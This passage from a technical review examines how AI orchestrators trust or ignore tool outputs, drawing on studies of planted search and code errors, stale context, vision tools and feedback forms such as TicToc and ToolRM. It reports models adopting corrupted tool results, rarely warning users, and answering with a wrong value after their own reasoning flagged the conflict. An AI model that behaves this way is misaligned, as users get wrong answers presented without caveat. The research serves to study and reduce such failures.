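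But a high displacement rate can be consistent with good judgement, because a model doesn't know which of its answers are right, and an ordinary code executor almost never prints the wrong number for a correct program. GPT-5.4-mini solved 93.1% of the arithmetic problems alone and adopted the corrupted result on 49.1% of those it could solve. If an executor were right 99.9% of the time and its errors were independent of the model's, it would be right in about 99% of its disagreements with GPT-5.4-mini in which one of them was right. A model that had learned this would do well to accept the executor's answer. In the test, though, the executor was wrong every time, and the prompt told the models to use it. The cases with a reversed sign are better evidence of poor judgement, because the model could tell from the result that something was wrong.

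Yang and colleagues also ran the tasks with correct tool returns, which guards against rewarding a model that distrusts everything. Six of the models averaged 94.2% accuracy on search questions and 99.8% on arithmetic. Those figures include questions the models could already answer without the tool, so they are a weaker check for under-reliance than the rate at which a model follows the tool when the tool is right and the model's own answer is wrong.

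### Stronger models and longer documents

On a 90-question subset of the search test, four more capable proprietary models also adopted about half of the plausible wrong answers.

| Model | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9% | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6% | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.0% | 48.9% | 34.9% |

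These displacement rates are lower than the main group's 56.4% average, but the comparison is loose because they come from fewer questions, each attempted once with the tool and once without. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5 runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. The results show that the problem extends beyond small models, but they aren't precise enough to rank the four models.

The highest rates came from a test on long documents. Seven models answered multiple-choice questions using a sub-agent, which had the document and returned a report of eight to ten sentences. The models were right 99.2% of the time when the reports were correct. When the researchers replaced one decisive sentence with a false one that supported a wrong option, the adoption rate was 94.7% and the displacement rate was 91.9%.

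This is a serious weakness in a system that delegates reading, since one false sentence nearly always determined the answer. It is much weaker evidence that the orchestrators misjudged anything, because they could not see the document and had nothing to check the report against. Many of the answers that the report changed may also have been lucky guesses. Without the report, the models averaged 40.3% on the four-option questions, and a model that guessed at random on each attempt would be right at least two times out of three on 16% of them. Better judgement about the same report would not reveal the false sentence, so the remedy is to give the orchestrator access to the source or a second reader.

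Errors can also accumulate across tools. In a test of six models, each problem required looking up a fact and then calculating with it. Accuracy was above 98% when both tools were right and between 20% and 26% when both were wrong. A model then had to avoid both errors to reach the right answer, so accuracy was low even if it accepted each tool's errors only moderately often.

### Agreement with a graph network

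Wang and Vemuri gave agents a tool that makes its own mistakes, unlike the preceding tests, where the errors were planted. The agents had to assign research papers to one of 40 subjects. They could read a paper's title and abstract and get a predicted subject from a graph neural network, a model that learns from the connections between items, in this case citations between papers. The researchers scored the results against the papers' known subjects, without human ratings.

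Agents built on Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the network on 97.6% to 99.2% of papers. The same model's answers without tools matched its final answers only 17% to 37% of the time, so it had agreed with the network far less often before using the tool. The table groups the papers by how many of their linked papers share their subject. The perfect chooser picks the best result for each paper from the agent with the network, the agent with no tool, and an agent with a simpler tool that lists the known subjects of linked papers.

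| Linked papers with the same subject | Network alone | Agent with network | Agent with no tool | Agent with simpler tool | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 30% | 29% | 16% | 13% | 41% |
| 30% to 70% | 44% | 44% | 20% | 40% | 62% |
| 70% or more | 71% | 71% | 42% | 81% | 93% |

The perfect chooser would have gained 12, 18 and 22 points over the agent that used the network. Excessive trust explains at most part of this gain. The network was more accurate than the unaided agent in every group, so following it was better than ignoring it. Part of the gain comes from the simpler tool, which the agent with the network didn't have. Choosing by the usual signals of a tool's reliability would have closed at most about a third of the gap.

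The way the agents used the network is better evidence of poor judgement. They were told that its anomaly score was higher when the prediction was more likely to be wrong, and they had enough budget to request it. In 83% of cases they made exactly one call, read the predicted subject and stopped without checking the score.

Agreement with the network rose with model size, from 60% at 1.5 billion parameters to 97% at three billion and 98% at seven billion. Most of that increase was an improvement, because the 1.5-billion model was 12 to 28 points less accurate than the network alone when it could override the network's answers. Agreement barely rose beyond three billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Yang and colleagues tested a larger range of models and found that bigger ones generally adopted fewer corrupted returns, although not with every tool. The claim that stronger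 models defer more therefore holds for a narrow range of weak models and should not be extended to capable ones.

The near-total agreement may also be specific to the Qwen family and to the instructions, which told agents to gather evidence with tools before answering. Under matched instructions, two models of similar size from other families, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, agreed with the network only 53% and 60% of the time. As a result, they got only 32% and 36% of papers right, compared with the network's 49%. Copying the network, as Qwen did, was the better policy, which an agreement score alone would not show.

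### Correct results that models ignored

Some models trust their tools too little. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined models trained with reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python code. One problem was to find the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The model got 18 by reasoning and 17, the correct answer, by running code, but it answered 18.

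Xu and colleagues call this failure "Tool Ignored". They gave a language model the standard answers and had it audit more than 32,000 transcripts. In 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, the tested model's reasoning contradicted its code's output, and in more than half of those cases the model went with its reasoning. In all 16 combinations of four models and four problem sets, the code had been right in at least 15% of the errors.

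That 15% is a share of the models' errors, not of the correct results their code produced. Suppose a model solves 800 of 1,000 problems and its code printed the right result for all 800. If the model ignored a correct code result in 15% of its 200 errors, it ignored 30 of 830 correct results, or under 4%. The audit therefore shows that under-reliance accounts for a meaningful part of these models' errors, but they may still accept correct code results nearly all the time.

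The label also covers more than its name suggests. For a transcript with a wrong final answer, the auditing prompt asked whether the code's output was correct, but not why the model failed to use it. A model that misread or miscopied a result could therefore receive the same label as one that deliberately rejected it.

### Why some models over-rely and others under-rely

The studies seem to contradict each other partly because they use different denominators. Yang and colleagues divided by the number of wrong tool results, and Xu and colleagues by the number of wrong final answers. The same model can therefore appear to trust its tools too much by the first measure and too little by the second. The models in *MemToC* made both errors, failing to follow a correct tool in 7% to 14% of cases and giving up a correct answer in most of the others. There are also real differences between the studies.

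One difference between the two tests is where the errors came from. In the arithmetic test, the program was a single expression that any of the models could write correctly, and the error was introduced after the program had run. In the mathematics problems, the model had to turn a difficult question into a program, which the executor then ran correctly, so a wrong result was usually due to the model's own mistake. In that case the output is only about as reliable as the reasoning behind the program, and the model has good reason to question it.

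*Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2026) tested seven models on benchmark questions, once from memory alone and once with tools alone. For GPT-4o, only the tool-based answer was right on 7.2% of questions, and only the one from memory on 2.7%. For a version of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, the figures were 1.2% and 38.1%. These results suggest that preferring memory would be a mistake for GPT-4o but is right for a small model that calls its tools badly.

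The task also matters, even when the tool and the type of error stay the same. Yang and colleagues repeated the code test with school math word problems, using errors of the same size that left the sign unchanged. GPT-5.4-mini adopted 75.1% of sign-preserving errors in single-step arithmetic but only 17.5% in the word problems. For Gemma-4-12B, the rate fell from 40.7% to 1.7%. Without the tool, both models were less accurate on the word problems than on the arithmetic, so greater confidence in their own answers probably does not explain the drop. A word problem may give a model more ways to notice that a number makes no sense, though the experiment did not test this.

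Training is another possible cause. The models that ignored correct results had learned to solve mathematics by running their own code. They had probably seen many failed programs during training, which could have taught them to treat code output as one more step to check. Most of the models that deferred to tools were general assistants without this training. The instructions also differed. Wang and Vemuri's agents had to consult their tools first, while the prompt for one family of mathematics models described code results as "only auxiliary" and allowed the model to disbelieve them. Other models in that study received no such advice, so the wording cannot be the whole explanation.

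Nobody has varied these factors separately. A direct comparison would give the mathematics models corrupted results from correct programs, and give the general assistants the results of their own faulty code. It would record the unaided answer in every case and report both errors with the same denominators. Researchers could also count errors that arise in normal use, as *RSure-Agent* (2026) proposes for agents that analyse satellite images. Its measures cover how often a tool that ran normally returned a wrong result, and how often that error reached the final answer. They would also need a count of correct results that the agent rejected, because otherwise an agent could improve its score by rejecting every tool result.

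## Where misplaced trust comes from

An orchestrator's wrong answer can match a wrong tool return for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. The run's log can help to tell them apart, because it records the calls, the returns, the final answer and sometimes the model's reasoning.

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, sort such errors by what the agent did between receiving the tool's result and answering. Their agents answered questions about small data tables, such as which store had the highest revenue. A program altered the tool's result before the agent received it, for instance by attaching the right revenue figure to the wrong store, but left the table unchanged, so the agent could still find the right answer by checking the table. Tao and Yin classed an agent as blindly compliant if it adopted the altered result without gathering new evidence or mentioning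 a problem. GPT-5.4-mini, in one common agent framework, did this in 79% of the numerical tasks in which it received an altered result, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 26%. These scores come from comparing answers with a reference key, and human annotators agreed with the scoring of task success on 96% of 200 runs.

An extra call in the log doesn't prove that the agent recovered from the error, or even that it could have. When the program altered only the first result, retrying the task often helped, because the second attempt could reach clean data. When it altered later results too, agents still adopted wrong answers after checking. Readers of a log therefore need to see both whether the agent checked and what each check returned.

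### Training with tools that are nearly always right

Suppose that during training a tool is right on 98% of questions and the orchestrator is right on 75%, with independent errors. Accepting every tool answer scores 98%, and choosing the right answer whenever either of them has it would score 99.5%. Learning when to override the tool could therefore add at most 1.5 points, while careless overriding could lower the score by far more. Demonstrations in which the tool is always correct give the model even less reason to learn when to override, because they include no example of a justified override. A model trained either way could keep accepting every answer from a tool that is right only 60% of the time.

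This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 194 successful search transcripts in which every return was correct, then measured how often the models adopted planted errors. If such data teach models to accept what tools return, adoption should have risen. It rose by 12.1 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B, fell by 6.1 points for Gemma-4-31B and barely changed for Qwen3-30B. The training also made GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B less accurate when returns were correct, by 11.0 and 7.2 points respectively, so it may have damaged their use of search in general. All three models had already learned to use tools, and the effect of a small amount of extra training is weak evidence of where their original habits came from. A better test would train copies of one model with tools of different error rates and compare how they treat the same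 wrong return.

If this is the cause, logs would show the model rarely checking the tool's results and accepting them at a steady rate, however accurate the tool is. The model might still respond sensibly to explicit failures if its training data included them. The models in *MemToC* fit this pattern, since they usually declined to answer after an error message but adopted most wrong results. The pattern could also have other causes.

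### How the answer reaches the model

Yang and colleagues also gave six models the same kinds of wrong content in three ways: as a tool return, as information from the user, and as text under a "Context" heading. The table shows how often the models adopted it.

| Source of the content | Tool return | User | "Context" heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Sub-agent | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
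| Code executor | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

The models trusted search results and sub-agent reports about as much as claims from a user, or slightly less than a passage of context. They trusted the code executor much more than the user. On arithmetic problems that the models could solve unaided, the displacement rate was 39.4% when the wrong number came from the executor and 0.2% when it came from the user.

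When the user supplied the correct number, the models got about 97% of the problems right, compared with 86% when they had no help, so they were not simply ignoring numbers from the user. They could evidently use a right number and reject a wrong one, which makes it harder to attribute their acceptance of wrong numbers from the executor to a lack of ability.

The experiment shows that the whole arrangement matters for arithmetic, but not which part of it is responsible. The label marking a number as a tool return is one possible cause, but the conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool and in how the exchange unfolded. With the executor, the model wrote a program and received its output, under a prompt that said "Use the tool to solve the problem". When the user supplied the number, the model had no executor and could check the number only by doing the arithmetic itself. The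 models may therefore have adopted the user's number less often because they did the calculation themselves, rather than delegating it as they did with the executor.

How a tool's result is delivered can also cause under-reliance. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested agents on 158 multiple-choice questions that required a geochemistry simulator and whose answer keys were verified by running it. The simulator's reports can exceed 800,000 characters, and many agent systems save such long outputs to a file and show the agent only a pointer or preview. Agents that received a table of contents computed the correct value about as often as those that received the full report, but answered with it less often. Telling them that the report was authoritative stopped them from skipping it, and they then gave the correct value in 99% of the cases where they had seen that value. The cause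 is well supported because the agents ran the same simulator and changing the instruction largely removed the problem.

Developers can check for this cause by replaying a logged run with the same content delivered in a different way. If the answer changes, the model is responding to something other than the evidence.

### Doubt that doesn't change the answer

Some models adopt a result even after their own reasoning flags it as suspicious. Yang and colleagues studied runs in which models adopted a plausible wrong result, and examined the reasoning just before the final answer. On arithmetic, this reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of such runs for the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B and 96% for that of Qwen3-235B. It included the correct value in 73% and 64% of these runs, respectively. On search questions, it mentioned a conflict in 50% and 59% of such runs.

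A language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, assigned these labels. In a check on about 400 of the search runs, it agreed with the majority of three annotators 88% of the time and tended to report too many conflicts. The check did not cover arithmetic, where a remark about rounding or formatting could also count as a conflict. The cases in which a model wrote the correct value are therefore more convincing.

The percentages also leave out every run in which doubt led the model to reject the wrong result. Qwen3-235B mentioned a conflict and still adopted the error in 166 of 900 arithmetic runs with planted errors, or 18%, and Qwen3-30B did so in 35%. Doubt may therefore have helped these models often, even though it failed in nearly all the cases that the study selected. Two GPT models mentioned conflicts in only 4% and 14% of the arithmetic runs in which they adopted the error, but OpenAI releases only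 summaries of their reasoning, which may omit doubts the models expressed.

Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained planted errors included a warning to the user about the tool's result. Two-thirds of those warnings came from one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, on search questions. Without that model, the rate was 1.5%.

Zhang and colleagues likewise found that cautious language is a poor sign of cautious behaviour. Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to fail when it used more hedging words in its first step. A simple statistical model predicted failure from features of that step, such as hedging and the overlap between the question and the search result. Given one failed run and one successful run, it rated the failed one as riskier about 80% of the time. It did little better than chance when later searches could return good evidence, so an early warning in a log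 does not mean that the run will fail.

There is also some evidence of a difference inside the models. Yang and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, on three models that had just received a result from the code executor. Among results the models went on to accept, the probes separated correct from corrupted ones almost perfectly. But a probe can use any difference between the two sets, perhaps including how the altered numbers were printed, so this doesn't establish that the models recognised an error and suppressed it.

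The failure has been demonstrated, at least for the two Qwen models, but its cause is unknown. The models may have given the instruction to use the tool more weight than their own doubts, or their written reasoning may have had limited influence on the final answer. The pattern is easy to find in logs that include reasoning. The model raises an objection or states a correct value, often makes some extra calls, and then answers with the tool's wrong value and no warning.

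### Search engines and code interpreters

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue that different kinds of tools affect a model's confidence differently. Evidence tools, such as web search, supply outside information that may be irrelevant or wrong. Verification tools, such as code interpreters, run a program and report the result.

Their pilot study tested one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in three settings: without tools, prompted to use them, and trained with reinforcement learning to use them. The model stated its confidence in each answer, and the study checked the answers against answer keys. The table gives the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three settings, so lower is better.

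| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA (facts) | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Code | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Training with search raised the model's confidence in wrong answers by 7 and 11 points compared with having no tool, while training with code lowered it by 8 to 10. The trained model was also more accurate in every case. On Natural Questions, for example, its accuracy rose from 15.5% to 43.1%, even as it became more confident in its wrong answers.

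The contrast between search and code is weak. When the model was only prompted to use tools, its confidence in wrong answers was about the same with either one, at 90% to 92%. Search raised confidence and code lowered it because the model without tools was much more confident about mathematics than about facts. A clear gap between the tools appeared only after training, and the search and code versions differed in both training method and task. Even at its lowest, the model's confidence in wrong answers with code was 87%. The pilot also does not report confidence in right answers, so code may have lowered the model's confidence generally without helping it tell right answers from wrong ones.

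Xuan and colleagues suggest that code makes some errors visible because a faulty program often crashes. A search almost always returns something, so a model may assume it has found the answer when it has only found information. They did not test this explanation, but it implies that code offers little protection when a wrong result arrives without an error message. In Zhang and colleagues' small trial, a corrupted calculator returned such results, and the model was far less accurate with them than with no results at all.

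With vision tools, the orchestrator can sometimes check the tool's output against the image. *ToolGate* (2026) recorded a model's answer before and after each tool call. In 309 cases, the first answer was right and the tool's output was wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). This rate is well below the displacement rates for search, but the comparison is rough. Another AI model judged whether the tool outputs were correct, and two rounds of its judgements disagreed on 35% of cases.

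The pilot showed that confidence moved in different directions in one small model, but the explanation is plausible rather than established. To look for this cause, a developer would need to log the model's confidence before and after each tool call. The warning sign is a rise in confidence after a search that didn't return the answer.

### Judging a result by its appearance

An orchestrator with no record of a tool's past accuracy can judge the tool's answer by little except the answer itself. Wang and Vemuri repeated their test of agents using a graph network on a second set of documents, Wikipedia articles about computer science with known subjects. The agents trusted the network almost equally whether its answers were mostly right or mostly wrong. When few linked articles shared an article's subject, the agents agreed with the network 98% of the time and were right on 25% of articles.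 When most linked articles shared it, they agreed 100% of the time and were right on 96%.

Telling models how reliable a source is may not be enough to change this. Yang and colleagues attached reliability labels to corrupted search results but did not tell the six models to consider the labels. The models adopted wrong answers 73.8% of the time when the label was "low", 74.6% when it was "high" and 75.4% with no label. Naming the source as Reuters or X made no significant difference either. Every result in a search carried the same label, so the labels could not help a model choose between results, but a low rating should still have led it to rely more on its own knowledge. When instructed to consider the labels, the models adopted wrong answers 4.4 percentage points less often with "low" than with "high".

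The arithmetic test suggests what models rely on instead. GPT-OSS-120B adopted every wrong logarithm but only half of the wrong results for powers. The researchers had reversed the sign of the result in about half of the problems of each type, and a positive number raised to a power can never be negative. The model's results are consistent with it rejecting impossible negative powers and accepting everything else. A logarithm can be negative, so a reversed sign is harder to notice, although every correct logarithm in this test was positive. Across all 14 models, adoption of wrong results ranged from 13% for addition, where errors are easy to spot, to 57% for logarithms.

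These experiments show that models can fail to use information about reliability and can respond to how obvious an error is. They may also accept long or detailed tool outputs more readily, but the X-ray case, in which an orchestrator chose the wrong tool's longer analysis, is a single example. A proper test would vary only the length and detail of a tool's explanation while keeping its conclusion the same. In logs from normal use, signs of misplaced trust would be acceptance rates that rise with an output's length but not with its accuracy, and available reliability scores that the model never requests.

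### Old results treated as current

A tool's output describes the world at the moment of the call, but it stays in the orchestrator's context after the world has changed. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a shop's settings and learns that orders of 100 or more qualify for free shipping. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When asked about an order of 60, the agent wrongly says the order does not qualify.

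To measure misplaced trust, researchers gave three models 40 factual questions and a folder of documents in which they had falsified some of the evidence. As soon as a model read a false passage, a program restored the original. The researchers then compared the models' final answers with the original answer key.

| Model | Documents never changed | Changed without notice | Changed with an alert |
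|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 20 | 26 |
| GLM 5.2 | 40 | 15 | 23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40 | 24 | 31 |

The table shows the number of correct answers out of 40. The failures without notice are poor evidence of misjudgement, because the models had no sign that anything had changed and rereading every file before each answer would be wasteful. The alert is the fairer test because it identified the changed file, yet the models still missed 9 to 17 questions that they answered correctly when the documents stayed the same. When software replaced or removed the outdated text, all three models answered all 40 correctly. Outdated text is the most clearly demonstrated of the causes, since replacing or removing it eliminated the errors, although the researchers staged every change and used only 40 questions.

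Models can keep using outdated information even when tool results contradict it. *STT-Arena* (2026) tests models in simulated environments that change during a task and lists acting on an outdated state as a dominant failure. In one run, a model kept retrying a route after it was blocked. *STALE* (2026) found a related weakness in LightMem, a system that stores information for an agent to use later. LightMem kept both old and new facts without reliably deciding which applied. In one case, the agent recognised a change when asked about it directly, but still gave Seattle-specific advice when a later question assumed the outdated fact.

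Saved experience can also make an agent less likely to check its environment again. *Experience Rot* (2026) cites a study in which agents with records from earlier versions of an environment made fewer tool calls but were no more successful, and in several settings did worse. Knowing when to check again is also difficult. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) reports that models without timestamps did little better than chance at matching human preferences.

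This cause may not be visible at all in an ordinary transcript, because the answer agrees with a return that was correct when the tool produced it. To detect it, developers need a log of when each return arrived and which version of the source it came from. They can then look for answers that match an old version, where the orchestrator made no new call between the source changing and the answer.

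## Choosing the form of human feedback

People can teach an orchestrator which tool outputs to trust, but what it learns depends on what they see and mark. The table applies six forms of feedback to the X-ray case, in which MedGemma's brief answer was right and Lingshu's detailed one was wrong.

| Form | What the person sees | What they mark | Cost | What it can teach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The X-ray and the question | The right option | One expert reading, reusable for any tool or response | Which tool was right, and how often on each type of question |
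| Preference between whole responses | Two finished answers | The better one | Low, if the rater can judge the subject | Whatever made the answer seem better, including its style |
| Judgement on the decision | The X-ray, the question and both tool returns | Accept MedGemma, accept Lingshu, check, or override both | One short judgement, often from several people | When to accept, check or override |
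| Correction or demonstration | The whole transcript | A rewritten answer that adopts MedGemma's conclusion and gives the reason | High, because an expert has to write | What evidence to look for |
| Marks on each step | The whole transcript | Each call and each piece of reasoning, as right or wrong | High, with one mark per step | Where the run went wrong |
| Signals from use | The final answer, in the course of work | Nothing, but software records whether the doctor keeps it, edits it or asks again | Almost nothing | What users accept |

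A correct-answer label is the easiest form of feedback to reuse. Once a radiologist has marked the right option, a program can compare it with MedGemma's answer, Lingshu's, and anything the orchestrator writes later. The radiologist doesn't need to see the tools' answers, so Lingshu's long analysis cannot influence the label. However, the label shows only whether an answer was right, not whether the orchestrator had good reason to choose it. If everything the orchestrator could see favoured Lingshu but Lingshu was wrong, accepting its answer would be a sound decision that still counted as an error. Such cases average out over many questions of the same type, but they add noise when labels are few.

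A person judging the orchestrator's decision can consider what it should have done with the information it had. This is particularly useful for teaching it to check. The two tools have similar overall accuracy, so a judge who sees them contradict each other could reasonably mark "check" without knowing which is right. A judge who already knows the answer will name the right tool instead. The developer therefore has to decide whether to show judges the correct answer, because this changes what the orchestrator learns.

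Corrections carry the most information per case and can supply examples of justified overrides. But a radiologist may base a correction on an image detail that the orchestrator cannot detect. The orchestrator would then learn to state the reason without detecting that detail, and might repeat it for X-rays where it is false.

Marking every step is expensive for what it adds here. *ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz et al., 2025) notes that step marks give finer control than a single outcome score but require costly annotation, and that outcome scores can bring comparable gains but don't guarantee that each step is reliable. In the X-ray transcript, both calls were correct, and the error was in choosing between their results. A person marking every step would spend most of the time on steps that went well, so a developer who cares mainly about trust could ask only about that choice.

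### How preferences can reward style

A preference between whole responses combines everything the rater liked or disliked into one label. Suppose one response adopts MedGemma's correct conclusion in a sentence, and another adopts Lingshu's wrong conclusion with a detailed explanation. Suppose also that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and value a correct conclusion at 1 point and a detailed explanation at 1.5. The wrong response then leads by half a point, and raters will prefer it 62% of the time. If they cannot read X-rays, the correct conclusion adds nothing for them, and they will prefer the wrong response 82% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices would score the wrong response higher.

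Many pairs contain no information about which tool to trust because both responses adopt the same answer. In the earlier example of eight attempts at the X-ray question, two adopted MedGemma's answer and six adopted Lingshu's. Those attempts form 28 possible pairs, and in 16 of them both responses adopt the same answer. In 15 of those 16, both adopt Lingshu's answer, which is wrong, so a rater can only reward the response that is better written.

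Developers can reduce the problem by building pairs of responses that differ only in the decision. Both responses would use the same tool outputs and match in length and detail, but each would adopt a different tool's conclusion. The 1.5 points for explanation would then cancel out, and raters who value correctness at 1 point would choose the right response 73% of the time. Raters would effectively be judging the decision, which they could do faster by reading the two tool outputs directly. Asking raters for their reasons doesn't help if training discards those reasons, as happened with WebGPT.

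### Judging one decision: TicToc

Cheng and colleagues collected the most complete set of decision-level feedback for *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*. Their dataset, TicToc, covers whether an assistant should answer from an earlier tool result or call the tool again. It can teach a model when to recheck an old result, but not which of two conflicting tools to believe. The labels are live human judgements, and there is no answer key to check them against.

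The team designed 76 scenarios in which information changes at different speeds. In 29, it is nearly static, as with published regulations; in 25, it changes from time to time, as with hotel availability; and in 22, it can change within seconds or minutes, as with a stock exchange's order book. The team wrote four example conversations for each scenario and had GPT-4o generate more. GPT-4.1 removed poor ones and people inspected the rest, leaving 1,864 conversations. Each ends with a request, and the right way to handle it depends on whether an earlier tool result is still valid. For example, a user might look up two items separately and then ask for a comparison, or book a flight and later ask whether the booking went through.

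Every conversation appears with three different gaps before the final request, which gives 5,592 samples. The gaps average 3 seconds, 3 minutes and 3 hours for fast-changing scenarios, and 3 minutes, 3 days and 3 months for nearly static ones. Because the three versions of a conversation are otherwise identical, any difference between a person's labels for them should come from the elapsed time. A developer could use the same design for X-rays by keeping the image and both tools' outputs fixed and varying only the tools' past accuracy on that type of image.

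The annotators were students and paid crowdworkers. They read the conversation, saw how much time had passed, and chose one of four options: answer directly, lean towards answering directly, lean towards calling the tool, or call the tool. At least five people judged each sample. As the elapsed time increases, a consistent person should either keep the same answer or move towards calling the tool. The team therefore rejected surveys with repeated reversals, which let them identify careless raters without needing a correct answer for each sample.

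Collecting five judgements per sample cost about $1,800 in total, or about 6 cents per judgement. The price was low partly because the task required no expertise, since most people know that share prices change faster than regulations.

To combine the judgements, Cheng and colleagues scored the options from 0 to 3 and averaged each sample's scores. They kept only samples with an average below 0.5 or above 2.5. Even a sample for which four of five people choose "answer directly" and one chooses "call the tool" is dropped, because its average is 0.6. This left 3,016 samples, or 54%. They report overall agreement of 0.857 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

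Cheng and colleagues contradict themselves in describing this step. They score answering directly as 0 and calling the tool as 3, and they keep the same direction when they describe their training. An average below 0.5 should therefore mean that people wanted a direct answer. Yet they say that people preferred the tool in the 1,112 samples with averages below 0.5 and a direct answer in the 1,904 with averages above 2.5.

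Another result suggests that the experiments used the labels the right way round. Adding example rules to the prompt substantially raised agreement with the human labels for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. One rule explained that a gardening assistant need not measure soil moisture again after five minutes but should do so after four days. If the labels had been reversed, following such rules would have lowered agreement. The mistake is therefore probably in the wording, but it is still unclear which class has 1,112 samples and which has 1,904. Anyone training on TicToc should first read some labelled samples, because reversed labels would teach a model to call tools exactly when it doesn't need to.

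The filter also removed 2,576 samples on which people were unsure or disagreed. Dropping them makes the test cleaner, but disagreement among people can be useful when tools conflict. For example, if five radiologists split three to two over which tool to accept, a developer might keep the case and label it "check".

### What the models did on TicToc

Cheng and colleagues scored models with a normalized alignment rate, which averages how often the model called the tool when people preferred a call and how often it didn't call it when they preferred a direct answer. A model that always calls the tool scores 50%, as does one that never calls it. Under plain accuracy, a model that never calls the tool would score 63%, if the class sizes are as stated.

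None of the 18 models did well. The best scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none exceeded 65% with them. Most models called tools more often when given timestamps, both where people wanted a call and where they didn't, which needn't improve the score. For example, a model that called on 40% of samples where people wanted a call and 30% where they didn't would score 55%, and it would still score 55% if those rates rose to 60% and 50%.

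When the researchers stated the elapsed time outright, most models did no better and a few gained between 1 and 4 points, so subtracting one time from another was not their main difficulty. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even among samples with similar elapsed times, so they may have used the number of turns as a rough measure of elapsed time. Written reasoning helped little. Across six Qwen3 models, fewer than 4% of reasoning traces contained a timestamp. On 25% of samples, the 1.7-billion-parameter version called the tool even though its reasoning concluded that it should answer directly. These samples accounted for 61% of its unwanted calls.

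These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 65% ceiling may not apply to newer ones. The decision was learnable despite the low scores, since scores rose sharply when the researchers trained five small models on part of the data with DPO.

Agreement with people is still different from being right. The conversations are synthetic, so there is no fact about whether a hotel room was still free three hours later. A model that matched the annotators perfectly would have learned their beliefs about how fast things change, including any mistaken ones. Those beliefs are probably good enough for stock prices and regulations, but a developer could not assume the same of lay judgements about X-rays.

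### Learning from what users do

Usage signals are the cheapest form of human feedback to collect but the hardest to interpret. For example, OpenAI introduced a router with GPT-5 in August 2025 that sent each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The company said it continuously trained the router on signals including when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness.

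The router did not have to judge answers, and similar signals would be ambiguous if a developer used them to teach an orchestrator when to trust a specialist tool. A doctor who receives a wrong conclusion from Lingshu and asks a stronger model may have noticed the error, or may simply want more detail. A doctor who believes the wrong conclusion will carry on working without complaint, so the log will record a satisfied user even though the orchestrator relied too heavily on Lingshu. Of the three signals OpenAI named, only measured correctness could reliably detect such an error, and it requires a trustworthy answer for comparison.

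OpenAI has since withdrawn most of this automatic switching. It removed the feature for Free and Go users on 11 December 2025, to maximise choice, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The Decoder, citing WIRED, noted that reasoning models can take several minutes and that most users don't want to wait. In June 2026 OpenAI let Plus and Pro subscribers turn switching on or off, and on 14 September it retired the feature for them, except for switches made for safety. ChatGPT Business still has a setting for automatic extra thinking, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

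The company also said in 2025 that it planned to merge the fast and reasoning models. For eligible paying users who select GPT-6, a single model, GPT-6 Sol, now powers every thinking level from Instant to Extra High, but the user chooses the level.

OpenAI gave user choice as the reason for the first removal, so this history doesn't show that the router learned badly from its signals. If impatience did contribute, it illustrates another difficulty with usage data, in which someone who abandons a correct answer because it is slow may look the same as someone who rejects a wrong one.

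### Preference data without raters

Developers can also produce preference pairs without asking anyone to compare responses. Agarwal and colleagues at IBM did this to train ToolRM, a set of reward models for tool calls. They took public datasets that pair a user's request with a correct call and had 11 open models attempt the same requests. When an attempt differed from the correct call, they paired the two and labeled the attempt as rejected. They then used the resulting 180,000 training examples and the Bradley-Terry model to train ToolRM to score the correct call above the rejected one.

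Agarwal and colleagues developed ToolRM, a reward model specialised for tool calls, because general reward models did poorly. They built a test of 1,500 requests, each with a correct and an incorrect call. The most common error, in 650 cases, was a wrong parameter value, such as five players in a game instead of six. Reward models trained on human preferences about ordinary text often failed to score the correct call higher. Large language models acting as judges were right more than 80% of the time, and the largest version of ToolRM did best. Using ToolRM to pick the best of several candidate calls improved performance by up to 25% on average across their benchmarks. All of these scores come from comparison with reference calls, not from live human ratings.

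The failure of the general reward models fits the concern about whole-response preferences. A reward model trained on people's comparisons of text learns from what those people notice, and they can easily overlook a single wrong digit in a tool call.

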